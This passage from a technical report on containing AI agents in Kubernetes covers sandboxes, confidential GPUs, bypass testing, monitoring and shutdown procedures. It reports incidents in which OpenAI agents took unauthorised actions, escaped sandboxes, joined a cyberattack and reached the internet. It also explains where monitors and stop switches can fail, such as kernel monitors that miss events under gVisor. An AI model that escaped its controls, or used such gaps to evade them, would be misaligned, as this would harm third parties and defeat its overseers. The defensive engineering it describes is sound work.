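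Connections to the GPU also need protection. Earlier systems encrypted data and copied it through a staging area in memory, which took extra time. Kaiser described a newer standard, TDISP, that encrypts traffic directly on the PCIe connection.

NVIDIA advertises MIG instances with confidential computing for up to seven tenants on one GPU. The confidential modes in the Kata guide all use whole GPUs, so a team that wants confidential computing on MIG instances should check that its software supports it.

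Encryption has limited use if the data's owner can't tell what is running inside the virtual machine. *Attestation* lets a machine prove what software it started. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* explains the process for an ordinary server. As the server boots, it calculates a hash of each piece of software and stores the hashes in a security chip. A separate service then sends the server a random number. The chip returns the hashes with that number, which shows that the response is new, and the service compares the hashes with the expected values.

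For a confidential GPU workload, the evidence has to cover both the processor and the GPU. In Kata's tests, the virtual machine must pass this check before a key service gives it the password to download its software from NVIDIA's registry. Other systems could use the same method to release the key to an encrypted model.

The key service has to run somewhere the host's owner can't alter it. NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* places it in a separate, trusted environment. The customer also has to trust the companies that made the processor and the GPU. In Kata's setup, NVIDIA's own remote service helps verify the GPU.

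**What an agent can still do.** Confidential computing doesn't limit an agent's actions. If an agent inside a confidential virtual machine reads a hostile instruction, it can still misuse every tool, file and network connection it can reach. Attestation doesn't detect this, because the software that started is the software the owner approved, and the agent's behaviour changed only afterwards.

Companies can confuse protecting a workload from its host with protecting the host from the workload, because the same products often do both. Anthony (2026), in *Confidential computing and AI agents push KubeVirt VMs forward*, reports that confidential computing is increasing interest in KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes, and that Red Hat also promotes KubeVirt for agent sandboxes. A virtual machine helps with both kinds of protection, but encrypting its memory only helps protect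 the workload from the host.

Confidential computing can work against other safeguards on an agent. A credential proxy is meant to keep secrets away from the agent, but attestation releases them into the virtual machine. The encryption that stops a host's administrator from reading private data also stops the company's monitoring software from examining the agent from outside the virtual machine.

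A better arrangement runs the model server in the confidential virtual machine and the agent in a separate sandbox. The model and its inputs stay hidden from the cloud provider, and the agent can't read the secrets that attestation released. The agent still needs the same tool gateway and network limits as on any other machine.

### Cleaning between tenants

When a GPU server passes from one tenant to another, NVIDIA tells the operator to wipe its memory, erase its local drives and return the firmware of every device to a known good state. Firmware, the software built into a device, needs particular care because it stays in place when one virtual machine ends and another starts.

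GPUs have to be cleaned before the next tenant gets access. Ubicloud's published sequence deactivates a partition after the virtual machine ends but has no separate cleaning step. A team that copies it should keep the GPUs out of the free pool until cleaning has finished and the firmware has passed a check. CLASTIX's *GPU-Based CaaS, Platform Engineering, and the Future of Multi-Tenancy* (2025) lists "GPU leases" among the measures for safe reuse in Clipp's design.

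Agents make these handovers more frequent. A research customer might rent a server for a month, while an agent may need a GPU for ten minutes, so a full clean after every session could take longer than the work. An operator can do fewer full cleans by reserving a group of GPUs for each tenant and fully cleaning the whole group only when the tenant leaves. The operator should still clear a GPU's memory between sessions that handle different users' data.

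This fits NVIDIA's advice to dedicate each physical server to one tenant where possible. It also reduces the risk that tenants will infer one another's activity from how shared hardware behaves, a risk that partitioning a device never fully removes.

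## Testing the limits and stopping an agent

The limits on the checkout agents are spread across the tool gateway, the API server, the network policy and each pod's specification. A mistake in any of them may produce no error message. An agent works just as well with an empty seccomp filter, or in a plain container where its owner expected gVisor. A team therefore has to try the forbidden actions on the running system and have a way to stop the agent if a limit fails anyway.

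### Trying what the list forbids

An attempt to scale the checkout service to zero should fail at the gateway. That result reveals nothing about the API server, because the request never got that far. Podala Narasimha proposes *bypass testing* to deal with this: the team switches off the controls above a given point and confirms that the remaining one prevents the harm by itself. For the checkout agents, the main tests would look like this:

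| Forbidden action | First control | Backup to test by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the service to zero | Tool gateway | The API server's admission policy |
| Delete the service | Tool gateway | The API server's admission policy |
| Read another team's logs | Tool gateway | The tool server's role, if it covers only `prod-payments` |
| Read a stored password | Tools that never return one | The tool server's role |
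| Read a Kubernetes token in a sandbox | No token in the sandbox | A monitoring rule that ends the process |
| Send data from a sandbox to an outside site | Network policy | No second network control, but the sandbox holds no credentials |

The published design would probably fail the first test because its admission policy doesn't cover the tool server's account. Podala Narasimha counts the API server as the last of three independent checks against a hostile log line, so failing this short test would change the result of that analysis.

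These tests should run in a copy of the cluster because they can involve turning off a gateway, which should not be done in production. Each test should also include a permitted request, such as reading logs. If the tool server has crashed, every forbidden request will fail, just as it would if the controls were working, but the permitted request will fail too. The logs should also show which control refused each forbidden request.

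Podala Narasimha finds that at least two layers address each of the ten threat classes. Coverage is thinnest for impersonation between agents, where the gateway is the main control and the network policy only supports it. A team short of time could start with that threat.

The tests need repeating after every change to a policy, role, tool or sandbox version. They should also run on a schedule, because a cloud provider can update a managed cluster without the customer changing anything.

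Past incidents also make good test cases. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave some staff a model that could work alone for long periods, and it took actions they had not authorised. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company halted access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then brought the model back with restrictions. OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged the missed actions to be low in severity. A replay like this is good evidence that a team has dealt with its old failures, but it provides little evidence about new ones.

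### When policies drift apart

The checkout design's rules are in several policy languages, and different people may maintain them. Podala Narasimha lists *policy drift*, where these rules become inconsistent, among the risks that remain even when every layer is in place.

Names are a likely reason for a limit to stop applying. The gateway policy identifies production by the prefix `prod-`, the admission policy identifies agents by the namespace `agents`, and the network policy also checks for a label on the pod. If a team moves its agents to a namespace called `ops-agents`, the admission policy no longer applies to them. The policy is set to reject requests when the API server can't evaluate it, but that doesn't help here, because the server evaluates it correctly and finds that it doesn't cover the new namespace.

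A team can look for drift by testing the same request against every layer and comparing the results. Layers can disagree even before anyone edits a file. In Podala Narasimha's paper, the table of autonomy levels allows a restart in staging with a notification, the sample gateway policy denies it, and the admission policy allows it without a notification.

Some differences are acceptable, since the gateway can reasonably be stricter than the API server. But if the written list forbids something outright and the design calls for a backup, both layers should block it. Keeping all the policies in one repository, as Podala Narasimha recommends for companies that use several clouds, makes the comparison much easier.

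### Watching the agent at work

Tests cover only the actions somebody thought to try. Podala Narasimha adds two open-source monitors, Falco and Tetragon, which use a Linux feature called eBPF to run small programs inside the kernel and observe what other programs do. Falco comes with a broad set of rules for events such as unexpected command shells, network connections and file writes. Tetragon can also intervene, and its published policy kills any process in an agent's sandbox that opens a file in the directories where Kubernetes and Amazon's EKS normally put tokens. The hardened sandbox has no token, so this rule matters most when a configuration mistake has put one there.

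This rule may not work in the sandbox it is meant for. Under gVisor, the Sentry handles the script's system calls, and in a microVM the guest kernel does, so a monitor in the host's kernel may not detect the script opening the file, or may record it under a different path. Podala Narasimha pairs the rule with gVisor and doesn't discuss this problem. A team should check in a test sandbox that the rule takes effect and, if it doesn't, collect events from the Sentry or from inside the guest.

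The API server's audit log is a second source of evidence. Podala Narasimha suggests recording what each agent identity normally does, as a *baseline*, and raising an alert when the identity takes a new kind of action, appears in a new namespace or makes requests at an unusual rate.

In the checkout design, though, the agents have no route to the API server, so any log entry under an agent's account is a reason for alarm. The baselines need to cover the tool servers' accounts instead. If many agents share one tool server, their combined activity can hide a single agent's odd behaviour, so investigators will need the trace that links each change to the agent that asked for it.

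Podala Narasimha regards a sudden rise in refused calls in the gateway's log as a strong sign that someone is attempting a prompt injection. But Yang and colleagues found that agents turned to more powerful tools after ordinary connection errors, so a broken tool could also cause a similar rise.

### Budgets and circuit breakers

An action that is harmless once can cause harm when repeated. Podala Narasimha gives each agent and each session a budget for tool calls, model tokens, spending and the number of changes it can make in a period.

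A *circuit breaker* stops the agent earlier, when its work clearly isn't helping. It trips after repeated failed attempts to fix the same object, after repeated policy refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that triggered the alert. A person then takes over the incident.

Suppose a failing database is causing the checkout errors and the planner keeps proposing to restart the checkout service. In staging, where restarts need only a notification, the breaker would end the loop after a few attempts. In production, an engineer must approve each restart, so the loop would produce repeated approval requests. The breaker is still useful there because it keeps the engineer from having to read the same request repeatedly during an outage.

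Podala Narasimha gives no numbers for any of this. A team can use the InfoQ team's limits for its own budgets, but the breaker's third condition needs more thought because a service may take several minutes to recover after a restart, and a breaker that checks after 30 seconds would open every time.

### Shutting an agent down

Podala Narasimha wants a single rehearsed action that disables an agent, which in practice means a script that carries out four steps:

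1. Revoke or replace the agent's workload identity, including its links to cloud roles, so that it can't obtain new credentials.
2. Scale the agent to zero copies. Deleting its pod may not be enough, because Kubernetes will normally start a replacement.
3. Apply a quarantine network policy to cut off any pod that is still running.
4. End the agent's sessions at the tool gateway, so that it can't call tools.

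According to Podala Narasimha, revoking the identity and ending the gateway sessions would stop the agent even if its pod kept running, because the agent has no other way to act. Operators can rely on this only if tests have confirmed that no other way exists. Credentials issued before the shutdown may also keep working until they expire, which is a good reason not to skip the quarantine.

A rehearsal is likely to turn up problems that the list doesn't mention:

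- The script needs its own account outside the `agents` namespace. The admission policy stops accounts in that namespace from changing anything there, and an agent shouldn't have access to its own off switch in any case.
- If the company uses software that keeps the cluster in line with files in a repository, that software may notice the missing agent and start it again.
- Sandboxes that the agent requested are separate pods and may outlive it.
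- The agent's temporary files disappear with its pod, so investigators may prefer to quarantine the pod first and scale it down once they have a copy.

The team should time the rehearsal from the alert, not from the moment someone runs the script.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI is the main public example of a company that found its limits on agents inadequate and rebuilt them. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, thousands of the company's agents got out of their sandboxes and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

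OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the response. The company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

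OpenAI has since required a stronger sandbox for any workload that runs code written by a model and for software that a model's output could compromise. New network controls should prevent a compromised workload or supporting service from opening a path to the internet by itself. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and began investing in automated tests that use its own models to simulate attacks.

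In the new monitoring, detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

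OpenAI says the security work came at "great cost and delays" to frontier research, without giving an amount. It estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it, though this varies a lot between workloads. In August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic considered its safeguards solid enough to continue without a pause. It also quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki cautioning that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, which limits how much monitoring that reasoning can reveal.

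On September 20, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times from the company's incident report. The last column shows the targets OpenAI had set in August.

| Interval | Reported time | August target |
|---|---|---|
| First access to alert | About 12 minutes | Alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern |
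| Alert to acknowledgement by staff | 3 minutes | None stated |
| Alert to shutdown | About 2.5 hours | Pause within 30 minutes unless the alarm is false |

Detection was quick, but the training run didn't stop automatically as it should have. Staff ended it by hand about 2 hours and 40 minutes after the first access. If the August rule applied to this alert, the shutdown came roughly two hours late. Like other controls, an automatic stop can fail without anyone noticing, so a team needs to test it too, for example by triggering a harmless alarm and timing the response.

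OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Kahn reports that before restarting, the company had to confirm that it had fixed the problem, and its testers had to attack the system again. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that every frontier reinforcement learning run should need structured safety documentation before it continues.

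The largest change is that frontier training now happens offline, with models using a stored version of the web in place of the live internet (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). This is stronger than a list of approved sites because the model no longer needs an outside connection for the task. Web pages from last month are usually adequate for training and evaluation, but they would not suit the checkout agents, which need to know what is going wrong now.

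OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes several layers of isolation around these offline environments. It also describes large-scale tests in which the company's strongest models attack the boundaries. Models can repeat such tests far more often than people can, which matters when the environment keeps changing. But a model capable enough to run them also needs strict isolation, and it may overlook some of the same things as the models it is helping to contain.

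The September delay was also a reason to make stopping faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all of the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that the monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. When the job next requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is back.

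With that last choice, one fault can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research. It is still the right choice for a stop mechanism, which would otherwise be least reliable in the situations it was built for.

The 35 seconds start when a person or program decides to stop the job. In September, most of the time passed between the alert and the shutdown, so a faster switch would have helped only if somebody had used it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If the alert again took 12 minutes, a working automatic stop would end the run in about 13 minutes.

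Control Room stops the agent loop by taking away the model, whereas the four-step shutdown mostly takes away what the agent can reach. Each leaves something running; for example, a script the agent has already started can finish without the model, so there is still reason to quarantine the sandbox after stopping the model's output. A company that rents its model can cut an agent off from it in a similar way without building anything like Control Room. In the checkout design, revoking the agent's cloud identity should do this once its existing credentials expire.

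A central stop also depends on controlling every place where the model runs. Stan reports experts' doubts about this for large public models, which run in data centres around the world that their developers may not fully control. An operations agent in one company's cluster is much easier to stop centrally.

### Measurements still missing

Podala Narasimha evaluates the layered design by comparing threats with its layers and working through four attacks on paper, but reports no attack success rates and no figures for the delay or cost the design adds. OpenAI's August figure of 20% covers only monitoring.

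There are good measurements of single controls, such as Ji and colleagues' tests of SEAgent, but these results can't simply be multiplied together, because the value of a layered design depends heavily on how independently its layers fail. Suppose three layers each miss one bad request in ten. If they fail independently, one bad request in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all rely on the same mistaken label, one in ten does.

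Podala Narasimha proposes experiments that would help to settle it. The main one adapts AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with hidden hostile instructions, to a Kubernetes cluster. Researchers would run it with no controls, with prompt-level defences only, with each layer alone and with the full set. They would record how many attacks succeed and how much useful work the agent still completes. Other experiments would time the gateway and the sandboxes, and count how many approvals each incident requires and how long people take to give them. The proposal also includes bypass testing, the only one of these experiments that a team can run on its own cluster without waiting for a benchmark.

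## The skills and standards this work now requires

Somebody has to notice that an admission policy misses the tool server's account, and know how to fix it. Large AI developers now advertise for people who can do this work, and two open-source foundations have adopted software for sandboxing agents. Both are evidence that isolation has become a core skill for deploying AI, but this evidence comes mostly from organisations that build sandboxes, and far more companies will only use them.

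### Six job advertisements

By the end of August 2025, Anthropic was looking for an engineer to design sandboxes for untrusted workloads. The job posting, *Staff Security Engineer, Container & VM Security*, lists expert knowledge of the Linux features that restrict a process, including namespaces, cgroups, seccomp and security modules. Candidates should also understand the internals of hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) and know how to write threat models for systems spread across many machines. Sample projects include combining containers and virtual machines to run AI-generated code, and building automated tests that continuously check the isolation.

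The AI developer Thinking Machines Lab wants much of the same knowledge. The minimum qualifications in its *Software Engineer, Sandboxing* listing include experience with containers, microVMs or sandboxes such as gVisor, and a solid grounding in the same Linux features. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Agent Infrastructure* also mentions deep expertise in these technologies, but mainly to make them run faster. The team built its own container management software because it needs to scale "far beyond what's possible with systems like Kubernetes".

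OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* posting covers more of the agent's surroundings. OpenAI wants "deep expertise in modern isolation techniques", hands-on experience with network security, and knowledge of workload identity on at least one major cloud. It considers familiarity with AI security problems valuable but optional. An experienced cloud security engineer could apply without having worked on agents, which makes sense because most of the mechanisms are older than agents.

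Some sandboxing jobs don't require a background in isolation. Anthropic's job listing for *Software Engineer, Sandboxing* includes it only as something strong candidates may have. The company mainly wants someone who can maintain a reliable, well-documented programming library for the researchers and developers who use its sandboxes. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Cloud Agents* role is on a team responsible for isolation, secrets and identity, but the listed qualifications describe a senior engineer of large online systems.

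| Role | Date | Annual pay | Minimum experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, container and VM security | Online by 31 August 2025 | $320,000–485,000 | 8 years |
| Anthropic, sandboxing | Online by 11 May 2026 | $300,000–405,000 | 5 years |
| OpenAI, agent infrastructure | Online by 8 June 2026 | $230,000–385,000 | Not stated |
| Thinking Machines Lab, sandboxing | On a job board on 26 August 2026 | $300,000–450,000 | Not stated |
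| OpenAI, cloud agents | Online by 18 November 2026 | $347,000–445,000 | 9 years |
| OpenAI, agent security | Still online in December 2026 | $266,000–445,000 | Not stated |

These salaries are high, but they don't show that employers pay extra for isolation skills. OpenAI's cloud agents role doesn't list isolation among its qualifications, yet it has a higher starting salary than the company's agent security role and the same maximum. Anthropic pays more for its container security job than for its other sandboxing job, but also asks for three more years of experience.

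The next table compares the roles by main area of work. "Expected" means the employer lists the skill among its main qualifications. "In the job" means the skill appears only in the description of the team, its duties or its projects.

| Role | Containers and VMs | Clusters | Networks | Identity | Accelerator isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, container and VM security | Expected | Expected | In the job | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
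| Anthropic, sandboxing | Optional | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, agent infrastructure | Expected | In the job | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Thinking Machines Lab, sandboxing | Expected | Preferred | Expected | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, cloud agents | Not mentioned | In the job | In the job | In the job | Not mentioned |
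| OpenAI, agent security | Expected | Not mentioned | Expected | Expected | Not mentioned |

Five of the six advertisements mention containers or virtual machines, and four expect experience with them. The sixth, OpenAI's cloud agents advertisement, refers only to sandboxing and isolation in general. Only one role expects knowledge of identity, so a company that copied the typical advertisement could hire someone who builds excellent sandboxes but leaves credentials inside them.

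None of the advertisements mentions isolating GPUs or other accelerators. This probably reflects how large companies divide their work, since one team can run the GPUs while another runs sandboxes that don't need them. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the skill is unimportant. A smaller company that lets agents run their own training scripts may need one person who understands drivers, MIG and NVLink as well as containers.

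Threat modelling, the closest match to deciding what an agent can reach, appears in three roles. Anthropic expects it for container security, OpenAI makes it a duty of the agent security engineer, and Thinking Machines Lab prefers candidates who have done it. Several advertisements include responding to incidents, but none includes building or rehearsing a way to shut an agent down. OpenAI's slow shutdown in September suggests that job descriptions should include this.

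### What AI conformance requires

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the non-profit that hosts Kubernetes, certifies platforms that can run AI workloads. It launched the certification programme, Kubernetes AI Conformance, in November 2025 (CNCF, *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments*, 2025). A platform must pass the ordinary Kubernetes tests and then meet additional requirements for AI (Google, *Kubernetes goes AI-First*, 2026).

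In March 2026, CNCF (2026) announced that the number of certified platforms had grown from 18 to 31 and that the programme now covered agents. It said existing sandbox technology would let agents work "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits". No boundary can guarantee this, because each one depends on software that may contain flaws.

The detailed requirements cover agents much less than the announcement does. k0s' *Kubernetes AI conformance* presents one Kubernetes distribution's evidence for the version 1.35 checklist. The checklist's twelve requirements include allocating GPUs, starting all parts of a training job together, adding capacity, collecting measurements and routing requests to models, but none requires a sandbox for an agent. The new technical benchmarks that CNCF named in March concern fast communication between pods, incoming traffic for models, and splitting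 a model's work across machines.

Other accounts of the programme support this reading. Google's account from April doesn't mention agents and describes stricter security requirements as future work. Pineda's CNCF presentation *Cloud Native AI* (2026) repeats that version 1.35 validates agent workloads, but its list of what the standard covers includes no agent requirement. Cloud Native Now's *CNCF Expands Efforts to Run AI Inference Workloads on Kubernetes Clusters* describes the validation as a check that sandboxed agents can move between Kubernetes environments, which is a test of portability.

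*Advancing Kubernetes AI Conformance*, by programme leaders Kuo, Tang and Fahlandt, includes a roadmap that assigns inference to Kubernetes version 1.36 and "agents?" to version 1.37. A version 1.35 certificate is therefore poor evidence that a platform can contain an agent. The requirements change with each Kubernetes version, so a buyer should read the checklist for the version on the certificate.

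The checklist's one isolation requirement is that only authorised workloads may use an accelerator. In k0s' test, a pod that hadn't requested a GPU couldn't find NVIDIA's tools or device files. When two pods each requested the only GPU on a machine, Kubernetes started one and made the other wait. The test is a useful check on which pods get a GPU, but it doesn't check whether one tenant's code can affect another's through a shared driver.

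k0s met a separate requirement for GPU sharing by running four pods on one GPU with time-slicing, which is unsuitable for tenants who don't trust one another. Pineda also presents clearing GPU memory between jobs as one of the programme's protections, but k0s' evidence includes no test of it. A company that shares GPUs between customers still has to make its own checks.

Most of the certification has relied on self-assessment. In September 2026, Cozystack (2026) announced that CNCF had accepted its self-assessment against all twelve requirements of version 1.35. Self-assessments can still disclose gaps. k0s, for example, reports that it has not implemented virtualised accelerators, which the checklist recommends. CNCF plans to add automated tests and a program to verify results, followed by standards for "Sovereign AI" with stronger sandboxing.

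The programme now has a permanent place to keep those tests. *From Working Group to SIG Architecture* (Muñoz and Goyal, 2026) describes its move from a temporary working group to a subproject of the group that oversees Kubernetes' architecture. Unlike a working group, a subproject can own code.

A certificate for a cluster also doesn't cover the programs running on it. Kubernetes' *Announcing the Workload Conformance Working Group* (2026) says that workloads have no comparable standard and that a new group is writing one. Operators currently have to check each application by hand before maintenance or an upgrade, according to the announcement. A standard that solved this problem would help teams that run long-lived agents, but it wouldn't establish what those agents should be allowed to do.

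### Sandbox projects join open-source foundations

On October 22, 2026, OpenSandbox joined the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts open-source projects for agents. AAIF's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes a common set of commands for creating, pausing, copying and deleting sandboxes, and another for running code and handling files inside them. With these commands, a coding agent can request a sandbox, copy a project into it, run the tests and have the sandbox deleted, and the developer doesn't have to rewrite the agent for each provider's commands.

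The same OpenSandbox request can create a Docker container or a Kubernetes workload. This is convenient for developers, but the isolation boundary may be much weaker in one than in the other. An engineer who moves an agent between them has to check what isolates the code, because the agent's program will look the same in both.

In November, NVIDIA gave OpenShell, its policy-enforcing sandbox for agents, to CNCF. The companies that build OpenShell into their products will govern it, according to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026). CNCF has also accepted Agent Substrate, Google's system for suspending and resuming large numbers of agents, and NVIDIA and Google are working to combine it with OpenShell.

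CNCF accepted OpenShell and Agent Substrate as "Sandbox" projects, a name that refers to its earliest project stage, not to isolation. CNCF's *Building secure AI agent infrastructure with OpenShell* (2026) argues that AI needs a shared foundation for security tools, but CNCF defines the Sandbox stage as "experimental projects not yet widely tested in production". They are also only two of the 231 projects that CNCF (2026) counts.

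Barkley reports that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell and that it has received tens of thousands of contributions in less than a year. These figures show strong interest, but they don't separate brief trials from use with live systems. The benefit of shared ownership is more certain, because competing companies can inspect and improve the same code without depending on NVIDIA's decisions. A buyer should still test the software as carefully as any other young project.

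### Certificates for people

None of the six advertisements asks for a professional certificate. AI Conformance can't serve as one because it certifies platforms.

The nearest established test is CNCF's Certified Kubernetes Security Specialist exam. Its 2024 curriculum includes role-based access control, network policies, seccomp and sandboxed containers, so someone who has mastered it could configure much of the cluster in the checkout design. The curriculum doesn't include prompt injection, tool gateways that act for a user, or the links between GPUs. An employer could reasonably accept the certificate as evidence of the cluster skills and test the rest with a practical exercise, such as finding the gap in a published admission policy.

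### Whether ordinary companies need specialists

Six job advertisements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab can't show what a hospital, a bank or a small software company needs. These employers are unusual because they train models by letting them run enormous amounts of code, and they build much of the necessary infrastructure themselves. The advertisements also can't show a trend, because there is no matching set from earlier years.

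There is little evidence about ordinary organisations, and it covers their practices, not their hiring. Pineda cites a CNCF survey of more than 1,000 organisations in which 7% deployed AI models daily and 47% did so occasionally. Companies that rarely deploy models may struggle to justify a full-time isolation engineer, although deploying models isn't the same as running agents. Pineda also reports that 39% of CNCF members running AI in production had no formal process for checking the security of their AI platform, but doesn't say how many members answered. In Prasakis's small survey of people who use coding agents, well under half ran them in an isolated environment. Both results suggest that isolation is not yet a routine part of the work.

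Managed services may also reduce demand for specialists. Google Cloud's *Why AI conformance matters for your GKE clusters* tells customers that GKE handles the underlying requirements "so you don't have to". Amazon, Microsoft and Google now offer managed sandboxes. According to *Beyond container boundaries*, Red Hat builds signed OpenShell images for its commercial AI platform. AAIF points out that when software can request a sandbox during a task, an infrastructure team no longer has to prepare each one in advance.

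Security is a good reason to buy these products. Even at Anthropic, the failures were in the parts its own engineers had written, so a company without specialists should be very reluctant to write its own sandbox.

Some companies cannot hand the work to a cloud provider. LeMagIT's *IA agentique* (2026), a French trade report, describes OpenShell and Agent Substrate as aimed at companies that run agents on their own premises. Those companies can use shared software, but they still have to install it, update it and investigate when it fails.

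Customers of managed services must also make some decisions that no provider can make for them. Amazon can give the checkout agent a virtual machine, but it doesn't know that scaling the checkout service to zero would stop shoppers from paying. The failures that NVIDIA's red team kept finding, such as missing egress limits, can occur even with a perfect sandbox. Preventing them takes someone who understands both the agent's task and its permissions.

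The customer also has to check that the provider's boundary is in place and up to date. A customer could easily miss the switch to plain containers in AWS Labs' test script, or the empty seccomp filter that Andronchik and Lokhmakov found.

These checks require far less expertise than Anthropic's container security job. An engineer doesn't need to know how to write a hypervisor to read a pod's RuntimeClass, try a forbidden connection or ask the provider which version it runs. It makes sense for most companies to teach these checks to the engineers who already look after their clusters and security. A specialist is worthwhile when a company builds its own isolation boundary, runs code for customers who don't trust one another, or divides GPUs among them.
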